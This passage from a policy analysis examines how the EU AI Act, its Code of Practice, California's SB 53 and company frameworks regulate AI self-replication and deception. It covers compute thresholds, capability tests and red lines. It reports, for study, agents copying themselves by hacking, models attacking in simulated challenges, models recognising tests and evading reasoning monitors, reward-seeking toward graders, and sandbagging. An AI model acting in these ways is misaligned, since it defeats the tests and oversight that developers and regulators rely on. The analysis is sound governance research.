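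The Act partly protects against this result. A model above the compute threshold stays in the category unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise, and the Commission can designate a model because of its impact even if its capabilities have fallen behind those of newer models. A moving standard also keeps the number of regulated models manageable, and defenders may have learned to counter an older model's methods. But whether a model can spread depends on the defences of the machines it attacks, not on how it compares with other models. A fixed level of ability, revised when defences change, would be a better standard for replication.

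### Companies outside the Code

The Code is voluntary. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. X signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers loss of control. As of 30 July 2026, Meta had not signed.

Meta still has to comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it places on the EU market. The European Commission expects companies that have not signed the Code to show compliance in other ways, such as by comparing their measures with the Code's. These companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Companies that honour the Code's commitments may receive lower fines, but signing does not prove compliance.

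A company that refuses to sign the Code still has duties, but they are less specific. Anthropic, which signed, has promised to treat deception and self-replication as possible sources of loss of control. Meta, which refused, has only the general wording of Article 55 to follow, with Recital 110 as a guide, and could argue that its own method addresses systemic risk without separate work on deception. The Commission could close this gap by formally approving the Code, which would give it general validity in the EU.

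### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The office can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, possibly with access to source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

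The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The Commission can also accept a provider's commitments to deal with a systemic risk and make them binding, much as it does in competition cases.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the office's first tool of choice, with formal powers such as fines reserved for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Dialogue is a reasonable way to learn about loss of control, since neither side knows exactly what good practice looks like. But it gives a provider little reason to adopt a stricter tier than its competitors unless it believes that the office will eventually use its other powers.

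Staffing is a more immediate constraint. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts to help with enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

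Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not neglect loss of control merely because there had been no visible "warning shot". This is good advice for a small team. It can't repeat every test in every report, but it can examine where a handful of developers have set their tiers for loss of control and ask them to explain the differences.

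Some of the AI Office's powers would be of little use against replication, even if the office were well staffed. A recall order can stop a closed model that is still on its provider's servers, but it comes too late for published weights or copies that have already spread. In those cases the office would have to act before release, when it may know little more than how much compute the developer planned to use.

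## Training compute as a trigger

Before developers have a model to test, they know roughly how much computation its training will take. Lawmakers in the EU and several US states use this amount, called training compute, to identify the most advanced models. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

### Estimating training compute

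Developers train language models on text split into tokens. For each token, the computer first runs the model to get a prediction, using about two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. This gives the approximation in the European Commission's guidelines:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

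| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | Just under the EU line of 10^25 |
| 120 billion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10^25 | Just over the EU line |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Over California's line of 10^26 |

The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of them for each token, so they need fewer operations than the formula gives for their full size.

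A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' top speed and the average share of that speed they reach. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes the chips run at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the EU threshold in about 23 days and California's in about 234 days.

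The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations in good faith could therefore have used almost 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

Developers also have to decide which compute to count. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training text and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. If it merges several models into one, it adds up the compute for each, so it can't stay under the threshold by training a model in pieces. It doesn't have to count failed experiments or safety tests. The exemption for tests is sensible, because otherwise more careful testing would move a developer closer to the threshold.

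### The thresholds and their legal effect

The EU sets two compute thresholds. A model that generates language, images or video and took more than 10^23 operations to train will usually count as a general-purpose AI model, which brings basic documentation and copyright duties. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

A provider that contests this presumption must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

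The California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results. The definition doesn't depend on how well the model performs. Exceeding the threshold has fewer consequences than in the EU, because the law's most demanding duties apply only to developers with high revenue.

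In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado reports that New York and Illinois now use California's threshold, as does a draft federal bill. The figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. No model on the market had exceeded the threshold when Biden signed the order, and Maldonado considers its technical basis weak.

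### Models that someone else modifies

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it further normally becomes the provider of a new model only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 operations. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

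The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It admits that few modifications currently reach the limit. The rule spares thousands of small companies that adapt models for customer service or translation, but it is poorly suited to replication and deception. With a tiny fraction of the original compute, a modifier could train a model to stop refusing to copy itself. That would change the risk considerably without making the modifier a provider.

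California's law also appears not to treat someone who lightly modifies a frontier model as a "frontier developer." The modified model is still a frontier model, because its compute total includes the original training run. But a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, that much compute on the model themselves, and the modifier has not.

### Does compute predict general ability?

The argument for using compute as a trigger begins with the claim that more compute produces a more capable model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that this claim rests on scaling laws. Researchers have found across many training runs that a model's errors in predicting text fall at a fairly predictable rate as developers add compute and data. Better prediction correlates reasonably well with better performance on practical tasks, although models sometimes acquire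 abilities that nobody forecast.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, tested this relationship by using benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models whose real figures it already knew. Its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 72B, the scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the real figure was 7.9 × 10^24. The model's actual compute therefore puts it below the EU line, even though its benchmark scores are what Epoch would expect from a model above it.

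An error of this size does not matter when comparing a frontier model with one trained on a thousandth of the compute. Compute therefore separates very large models from small ones well, but models close to a threshold poorly. Critics point to several developments that weaken the relationship further.

Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same resources. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a given average score on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. But model size isn't the same as training compute. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute to train than one with 3.8 billion, because its developer used about 11 times as many tokens. Some of the small models in Puri's data may score as well as larger ones because their developers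 trained them for longer. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned models to do well on benchmarks without making them much more useful.

**Reasoning at run time.** Many models now write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and they often do better with more time to do so. This computation happens after training, so it doesn't count towards either threshold. Caputo argued in early 2025 that the AI Act's phrase "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" would need a very broad reading to cover this source of ability. Run-time compute is in effect an affordance, because a deployer can give an agent ten times as much of it without changing the model's training compute.

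Both laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, so it can push a model over a threshold. If the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model in the table used another 1.5 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.05 × 10^25, and the developer would have to notify the Commission. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may improve an agent's skills much more than one used for predicting ordinary text. Epoch AI did not try to estimate the compute of OpenAI's o1 and similar reasoning models from their scores, because the usual relationship between scores and compute might not hold for them.

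In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "parent", which can pass on much of the parent's ability. The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the parent, but include the compute the parent uses to write private training text. If a developer trains a student with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, a tenth of them written by a parent with one trillion parameters, training the student takes 4.2 × 10^24 operations and writing the text takes about 2 × 10^24. The student stays under the EU threshold. If the parent wrote all 10 trillion tokens, the total would be about 2.4 × 10^25, well over the threshold. The EU rule therefore covers distillation that relies heavily on text written by the parent, but misses distillation that uses less of it. New York's law originally covered distilled models specifically, but Maldonado reports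 that legislators replaced this provision with California's wording in March 2026.

These developments make compute a weaker guide to ability than it was in 2023, when lawmakers chose most of these thresholds. It is still somewhat useful, because better methods also help the developers with the most compute, and the largest training runs will probably still produce most of the strongest models.

### Does general ability predict replication?

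A model that is good at many things is more likely to be good at dangerous ones, because both draw on the same skills. Copying a model to another machine, for example, takes skill in programming, networking and completing long tasks, all of which have improved along with general ability.

But the relationship is loose, and Palisade's results weaken the case for a compute threshold. With refusals excluded, the small Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 and beat GPT-5, which very probably took more compute to train.

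By this formula, the Qwen model is probably below the EU and California thresholds. It has 27 billion parameters, so it would need about 62 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold. The largest training set in the Commission's examples is 36 trillion tokens, which would put the model at about 5.8 × 10^24 floating-point operations. California's threshold is about 17 times higher.

By contrast, some models above the EU line cannot copy themselves at all. Epoch AI believes that the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 each took more than 10^25 operations to train. These models cannot take steps towards replication such as renting a server, though they may raise other concerns, such as convincing fake footage.

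Compute may be a better guide to whether copies of a model could survive attempts to remove them, since the largest models are the most likely to have the necessary skills. This remains a guess without tests of persistence.

Puri's work suggests that lawmakers could not solve the problem of small models just by lowering thresholds. He simulated disinformation, voice-cloning and other fraud campaigns using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. He found that ten older Nvidia chips, costing a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, could run any of these campaigns. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or training a recommendation engine took more compute. Puri's simulations mostly concern the compute needed to run models, but the difficulty is similar for training. A threshold low enough to include every model that can copy itself would also include many models of little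 concern.

### Does compute predict deception?

The difference between capability and propensity is clearest here. Compute might partly indicate how well a model could deceive. In AISI's replay of the July incident, for example, the more capable Anthropic models produced more excuses for the attack. A more capable model may simply be better at persuading itself or others of a convenient conclusion.

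Further training can make a model deceive less often. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Claude Mythos 5.1 attacked far less often than Claude Mythos 5. If Anthropic built the later version by training the earlier one further, the later version has used more cumulative compute. Apollo Research and OpenAI also made o3 take far fewer covert actions by training it more.

A regulator who knew only that a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train couldn't tell whether its developer had trained it to admit its mistakes or accidentally rewarded it for hiding them, because both kinds of training add to the total. A compute threshold can still help indirectly by identifying the companies that should be testing for deception, whether or not their models turn out to be deceptive.

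### Can regulators know the figure early and check it?

The strongest argument for a compute trigger is that it can apply early, because developers have to plan their compute before training starts. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a training run for which it intends to use enough compute to meet the law's threshold. A trigger based on test results can't apply until there is a model to test, and by then the model could already be copying files or misleading its overseers.

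Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, defend compute as the main trigger for this reason and because it is objective. They also argue that tests for known dangers cannot detect unknown ones, whereas a compute limit applies without anyone predicting what a model will do. They want governments to be able to stop very large training runs, which goes far beyond anything in current law.

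It is less certain that anyone can check the figure. Ansari (2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) summarises the usual argument that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large training runs need buildings full of chips and a lot of power, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and anyone with the records can count the operations. But Ansari points out that the EU and US rules have relied on figures that developers report, with no independent technical way to verify them.

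Some checks are already possible. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but each company's records cover only its own cloud and omit data centres that developers own. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when customers cooperate, though nobody has properly tested it against customers who disguise their work. Chips that securely count their own operations would be more reliable, but Ansari cites estimates that they would take up to four years to develop and another four to get into wide use.

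Outsiders can estimate compute only roughly. Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 estimates for models above 10^25 as high-precision, and most of those rely on details the developers published. A regulator with the power to demand records can do much better. The EU and California deal with a small number of well-known companies, so an audit of purchase records, electricity bills and training logs would probably reveal a large lie. It would be less likely to settle whether a model took 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

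### How many models the thresholds cover

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It identified 22 more that were probably below that threshold but could not be ruled out. Of the models for which it gave a figure, only two were above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, whose estimate was speculative.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how quickly the number of models above these thresholds will grow if investment follows its past trend. It counts only notable models with their own large training run, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, as one model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* makes a separate forecast for the EU threshold.

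| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 (count) | 33, and possibly up to 22 more | 2, one of them speculative |
| Start of 2027 (projection) | – | About 30 (range 10 to 80) |
| End of 2028 (projection) | 103 to 306 | – |
| 2030 (projection) | – | Over 200 (range 61 to 528) |

Maldonado objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred, which matters for a regulator as small as the AI Office. But counting models overstates the office's work, because one company's framework and security measures can serve all of its models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers. The office can probably cope if most of the growth comes from the same companies releasing more models, but it will find it much harder if dozens of new companies each have their own framework to read.

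### Raising or lowering the line

The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the whole AI Act, and several governments have wanted it to do so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, so a threshold of 10^26 would exclude it. Ansari cites researchers who recommend that figure, with regular reviews.

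The threshold in Article 51 remains 10^25, though the Commission made reviewing it one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. This is unfortunate for regulating replication, because the Commission needs workable criteria to designate a small model that spreads unusually well. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to changing it.

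California's process is slower but has a deadline. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider how early and how easily a developer can tell that the law applies to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Any change is then up to the legislature.

There are good arguments for both raising and lowering a compute threshold. One reason to raise it is that, as the largest training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer among the best. But better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use broad capability tests to decide when to adjust the threshold, for example when a model matches the previous best with fewer resources.

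The right choice depends on what the threshold is for. California's law directs the department to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier", which will tend to push the threshold up. A higher threshold makes sense if the purpose is to watch for abilities nobody has seen before. It makes less sense for replication, which doesn't become harmless when better models appear. If lawmakers raise the threshold to keep the number of covered models manageable, they should have another way to deal with the models no longer covered.

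### Compute as a first filter

The main reply to these criticisms, associated with the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, is that critics expect too much of compute. A threshold should determine only which models must be examined, with other evidence used to judge how dangerous each one is. On this view, it doesn't matter much that Sora is above the EU line, because its provider can explain why it isn't among the most advanced models, or assess it and find that it is unlikely to escape human control.

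This convincingly answers the objection that a compute threshold covers too many models. A company that can afford 10^25 operations can afford to test the result, and capability tests can then act as a second filter. Maldonado would rather base the whole definition on capabilities relevant to the risks and have a US government centre keep it up to date. But someone would still have to choose which of the many thousands of available models to test, and training compute is an easy way to start narrowing them down.

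The defence is weaker for models below the threshold. Nobody has to examine them, so a mistake may go unnoticed until the model has spread. The EU partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to designate a model regardless of its compute. California's law has no equivalent in its definitions. It encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold, and the legislature acknowledged in its findings that such models might one day need separate legislation.

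Even the EU's remedy depends on someone discovering that a small model is dangerous. If a 27-billion-parameter model is below both thresholds, neither law requires Alibaba to test it for replication. Researchers at Palisade found out what Qwen3.6-27B could do after anyone could already download it.

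## Capability tests as a trigger

A law could deal with replication more directly by requiring developers to test for it and setting a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which certain duties begin. If a model reached the threshold under specified conditions, its developer would have to take specified steps before training it further, using it or releasing it.

### A threshold for replication

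A legislator writing such a rule for autonomous replication would have to settle at least these points. The figures are illustrative.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| What testers measure | Whether the model, after one instruction, can obtain a machine, run a copy of itself there and keep the copy running for three days while defenders try to remove it |
| Threshold | Success in 1% of attempts |
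| Safety margin | The first duties begin earlier, when the model succeeds in 1% of attempts without any defenders |
| Who tests | The developer and an independent evaluator, both using a version of the model that does not refuse |
| What follows at the margin | Stronger security for the weights, limits on network access and a new test within three months |
| What follows at the threshold | A ban on publishing the weights, and no other release until the evaluator confirms that the safeguards would contain the model |

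A 1% threshold is less strict than it may look, because a model can keep trying to copy itself. A model with a 1% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. Testers would need 299 failures in a row to be 95% confident that a model's true success rate is under 1%. Palisade's result for Claude Opus 4.6 is based on 36 runs.

The safety margin allows for improvement between tests. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, it grows by a factor of about 2.4 in six months. Anthropic once used a fixed margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. It dropped this figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to predict how large the margin should be, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*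 (2026).

The consequences of a test result have to suit the model, since better security can contain a closed model but not one with published weights. A rule that delays a release should also state what evidence would end the delay, because otherwise developers can't tell the delay from a ban.

### From a proposal to company policy

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued that a new model can have dangerous abilities that its developer neither expects nor notices. They proposed that developers test each frontier model for how well people can control it and for dangerous capabilities, such as evading human control through deception and obfuscation. The results would determine whether the developer releases the model and with what restrictions, if any.

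They expected self-regulation to fall short and wanted governments to step in, possibly by requiring licences. Companies acted before governments did. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI credits METR with first proposing policies of this kind in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks have since served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

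### How three developers treat replication and deception

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have capability thresholds, but none has one for replication alone. Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint in 2024, explaining that replication ability at the original threshold did not justify stricter safeguards. Its current policy has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. This covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Deceptive ability therefore counts in combination with access, and the two together are a better guide to danger than either alone.

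OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A capability must meet five criteria to get a threshold. For example, it must be measurable and able to cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI studies replication and sandbagging as research categories but sets no thresholds for them.

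OpenAI's definition of the replication category also excludes any model that relies on abilities from the categories with thresholds, such as hacking. Palisade's agents spread by hacking, so OpenAI would presumably assess them under cybersecurity. But the lower cybersecurity threshold requires attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the automated discovery of useful security flaws. A model that can spread only through badly defended machines could therefore be excluded from the replication category and still fall below the cybersecurity threshold.

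OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and the EU Code. It divides loss of control into three tiers, which the company calls exploratory. At the lowest tier, a model deceives only in narrow scenarios when heavily prompted. At the middle tier, it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. At the top tier, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. The Code lists self-replication among possible sources of loss of control, but OpenAI leaves it out of its list. The nearest equivalent is the top tier's example of a model that can acquire resources and expand "against active countermeasures".

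Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a level for "stealth and situational awareness", but no separate level for replication. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that Google had earlier tried out warning levels for when a model starts to think deceptively. An earlier version of the framework described those levels as illustrative and set no criteria for accepting the risk. Under the current version, Google can accept the risk if safeguards reduce it enough, or if Google judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

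| Framework | Replication | Deception | What follows from reaching a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No separate threshold | Part of the threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Analysis in a published risk report; a promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Research category | Research categories for sandbagging and undermining safeguards | Safeguards before release; at the highest level, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
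| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Not named | Three exploratory tiers | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Google, April 2026 | No separate level | Level for stealth and situational awareness | An assessment of the remaining risk before external or high-risk internal deployment |

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a simpler rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

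- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

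"Highly capable" refers to automated AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and admits that making it measurable has been difficult. A model that could replicate itself or deceive but not automate research would not trigger either promise.

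The promises also don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies have similar models and some have weak safeguards. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in that case and would strongly consider it. It says it made the change because if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

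A unilateral pause might achieve little, but a promise that a company can withdraw when competition becomes intense gives the public little protection. This is a strong argument for putting thresholds in law, where they would bind competitors too. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

### A threshold that a model reached

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet Critical, the highest cybersecurity threshold in the company's own rules. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, reported that the company was pausing certain frontier training. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold and that it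 needed stronger safeguards. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The threshold evidently affected what OpenAI did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. But the company itself judged the evidence, chose the safeguards and began rewriting the framework, all within a few weeks. A legal threshold would need someone outside the company to do at least one of these.

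Breaking into well-defended machines is one of the hardest parts of autonomous replication, so a cybersecurity threshold can partly substitute for a replication threshold. But it would miss a small model that spreads through poorly secured devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes.

### Test standards in the EU Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* already requires signatories to define tiers of capability and to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. Under Appendix 3, testers must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as criminals who might misuse it could. They must also test the model with the tools and software it will have in real use, so a developer can't test a model meant for a coding agent only as a chatbot.

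The standards also require signatories to use state-of-the-art methods to minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. The Code suggests methods such as giving the model more computing time, better tools and further training.

Test teams should have access, where appropriate, to the model's chain of thought, its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators. If they search early and find none, they can go ahead without them but must account for the additional uncertainty.

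Signatories can skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially add to the risk. It must also have no known difference, such as a new propensity, that would foreseeably make it materially riskier. A model that sandbagged the benchmarks could meet the first condition, and its developer might not know that it failed the second. The AI Office should refuse this exemption for loss of control unless the developer has checked for sandbagging.

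### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a Department of Energy programme to test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers could not deploy such a system without taking part. Compute would thus determine which systems are tested, and the department would then evaluate, among other things, the likelihood of loss of control.

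The bill's definition of loss of control, which Stix and colleagues quote in full, is very broad. It includes subverting oversight or shutdown, but also behaving contrary to instructions, deviating from operators' rules and pursuing goals other than the intended ones. Read literally, it would cover both the agent that secretly copied itself to a rented server and a coding agent that ignores an instruction to leave one file alone. A test based on this definition would find some loss of control in almost every model.

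Stix and colleagues suggest three categories for separating these cases. An event is a "deviation" if it causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control if it causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control if it is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The department could record deviations and restrict only models likely to cause bounded or strict loss of control.

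The bill has not become law. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Red lines

Some scientists want outright limits rather than thresholds that trigger further duties. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together Chinese and Western researchers, proposed several red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Another ruled out systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026, and gave self-replication as an example. Governments have not reached such an agreement.

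A red line is easy to understand and leaves developers less room to argue about acceptable risk. But a ban on models "able to" copy themselves would have come too late for the small open-weight models that have already done so in tests.

Governments could ban particular conduct, such as letting a model copy itself to machines outside its developer's control. They could also ban publishing any model that has kept copies of itself running while defenders tried to remove them. Governments could enforce either ban against a known developer, but the second would require a capability test.

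### Why a good result may prove little

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) raises a more basic objection, and two of its authors, Kolt and Hadfield, had also contributed to the 2023 proposal by Anderljung and colleagues. The objection is that an agent that plans over long periods to achieve a goal can, if it is capable enough, recognise a test and behave well until the test is over. Testers could make the test more convincing by giving the agent real opportunities to cause harm, but then the test becomes dangerous. AISI's July 2026 incident, in which agents had real internet access, shows that this danger is not only theoretical.

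Gaming can make a test much less informative. Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous and that every safe model passes. If dangerous models pass 10% of the time by hiding their abilities, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 2%. If they pass 90% of the time, the chance falls only to about 18%. Models probably get better at hiding their abilities as their other abilities improve, so the test may become least informative for the models that regulators most need to understand.

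Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should identify them by the resources needed to make them. Relying on resources would bring back the weaknesses of compute thresholds. Today's models also do not clearly fit the description, since the AISI incident looked more like over-persistence than a long-term plan, although a model can recognise a test without having a long-term plan.

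### Evidence that models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both models and people recognised tests of agents more easily than tests of chatbots, which is a problem for replication tests because they test agents.

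Newer models appear more able to detect when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model in November 2026, described more signs that the model could detect evaluations. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Training may encourage models to do what they think a test rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions acted more in line with the grader's preferences. Such a model could do well on an honesty test by working out what the grader rewards, and behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading.

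However, recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote that the results in AISI's simulated hacking challenges were fabricated, but it still attacked in about a third of runs, perhaps because it treated the people involved as fictional. Test awareness can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, so regulators can't correct for it by adjusting every score by the same amount.

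### Testing for replication

The objection is weaker for replication because a model can't fake success. If a copy answers from another machine, the model can replicate under those conditions, whatever it believed about the test. Only failures are hard to interpret, and testers can deal with them fairly well by training the model to do its best.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, an AISI study by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), one team trained some of five models to underperform, and another team tried to identify them. The second team couldn't do so reliably from the models' behaviour or internal activations. But training the sandbagging models on a single correct demonstration of the task restored their full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, which made it a poor way to catch sandbaggers, but that matters less to a regulator who mainly wants to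 know what a model can do.

Testers could use a recording of a successful replication as the demonstration. The method may fail for tasks that nobody can yet demonstrate, such as surviving a determined attempt to remove every copy. Researchers had also trained these models to underperform deliberately, and a model that learned to do so on its own might resist further training.

Outside testers are useful here mainly because developers may not try hard enough to bring out a model's abilities. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A criminal with an open-weight model would use both. Illinois requires outside audits of the largest developers, but an auditor checking for replication needs to run the model as well as read the developer's paperwork.

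A safety margin also works reasonably well, because the relevant skills have mostly improved gradually. OpenAI goes a little further by treating the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also treated models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule this out. A law could make this the general rule by requiring developers to show that their models are below the threshold. Developers of closed models could instead show that the weights are secure enough to prevent a capable model from copying them elsewhere. Developers that publish their weights don't have this option and can't monitor the copies afterwards, so the test before release matters most for them.

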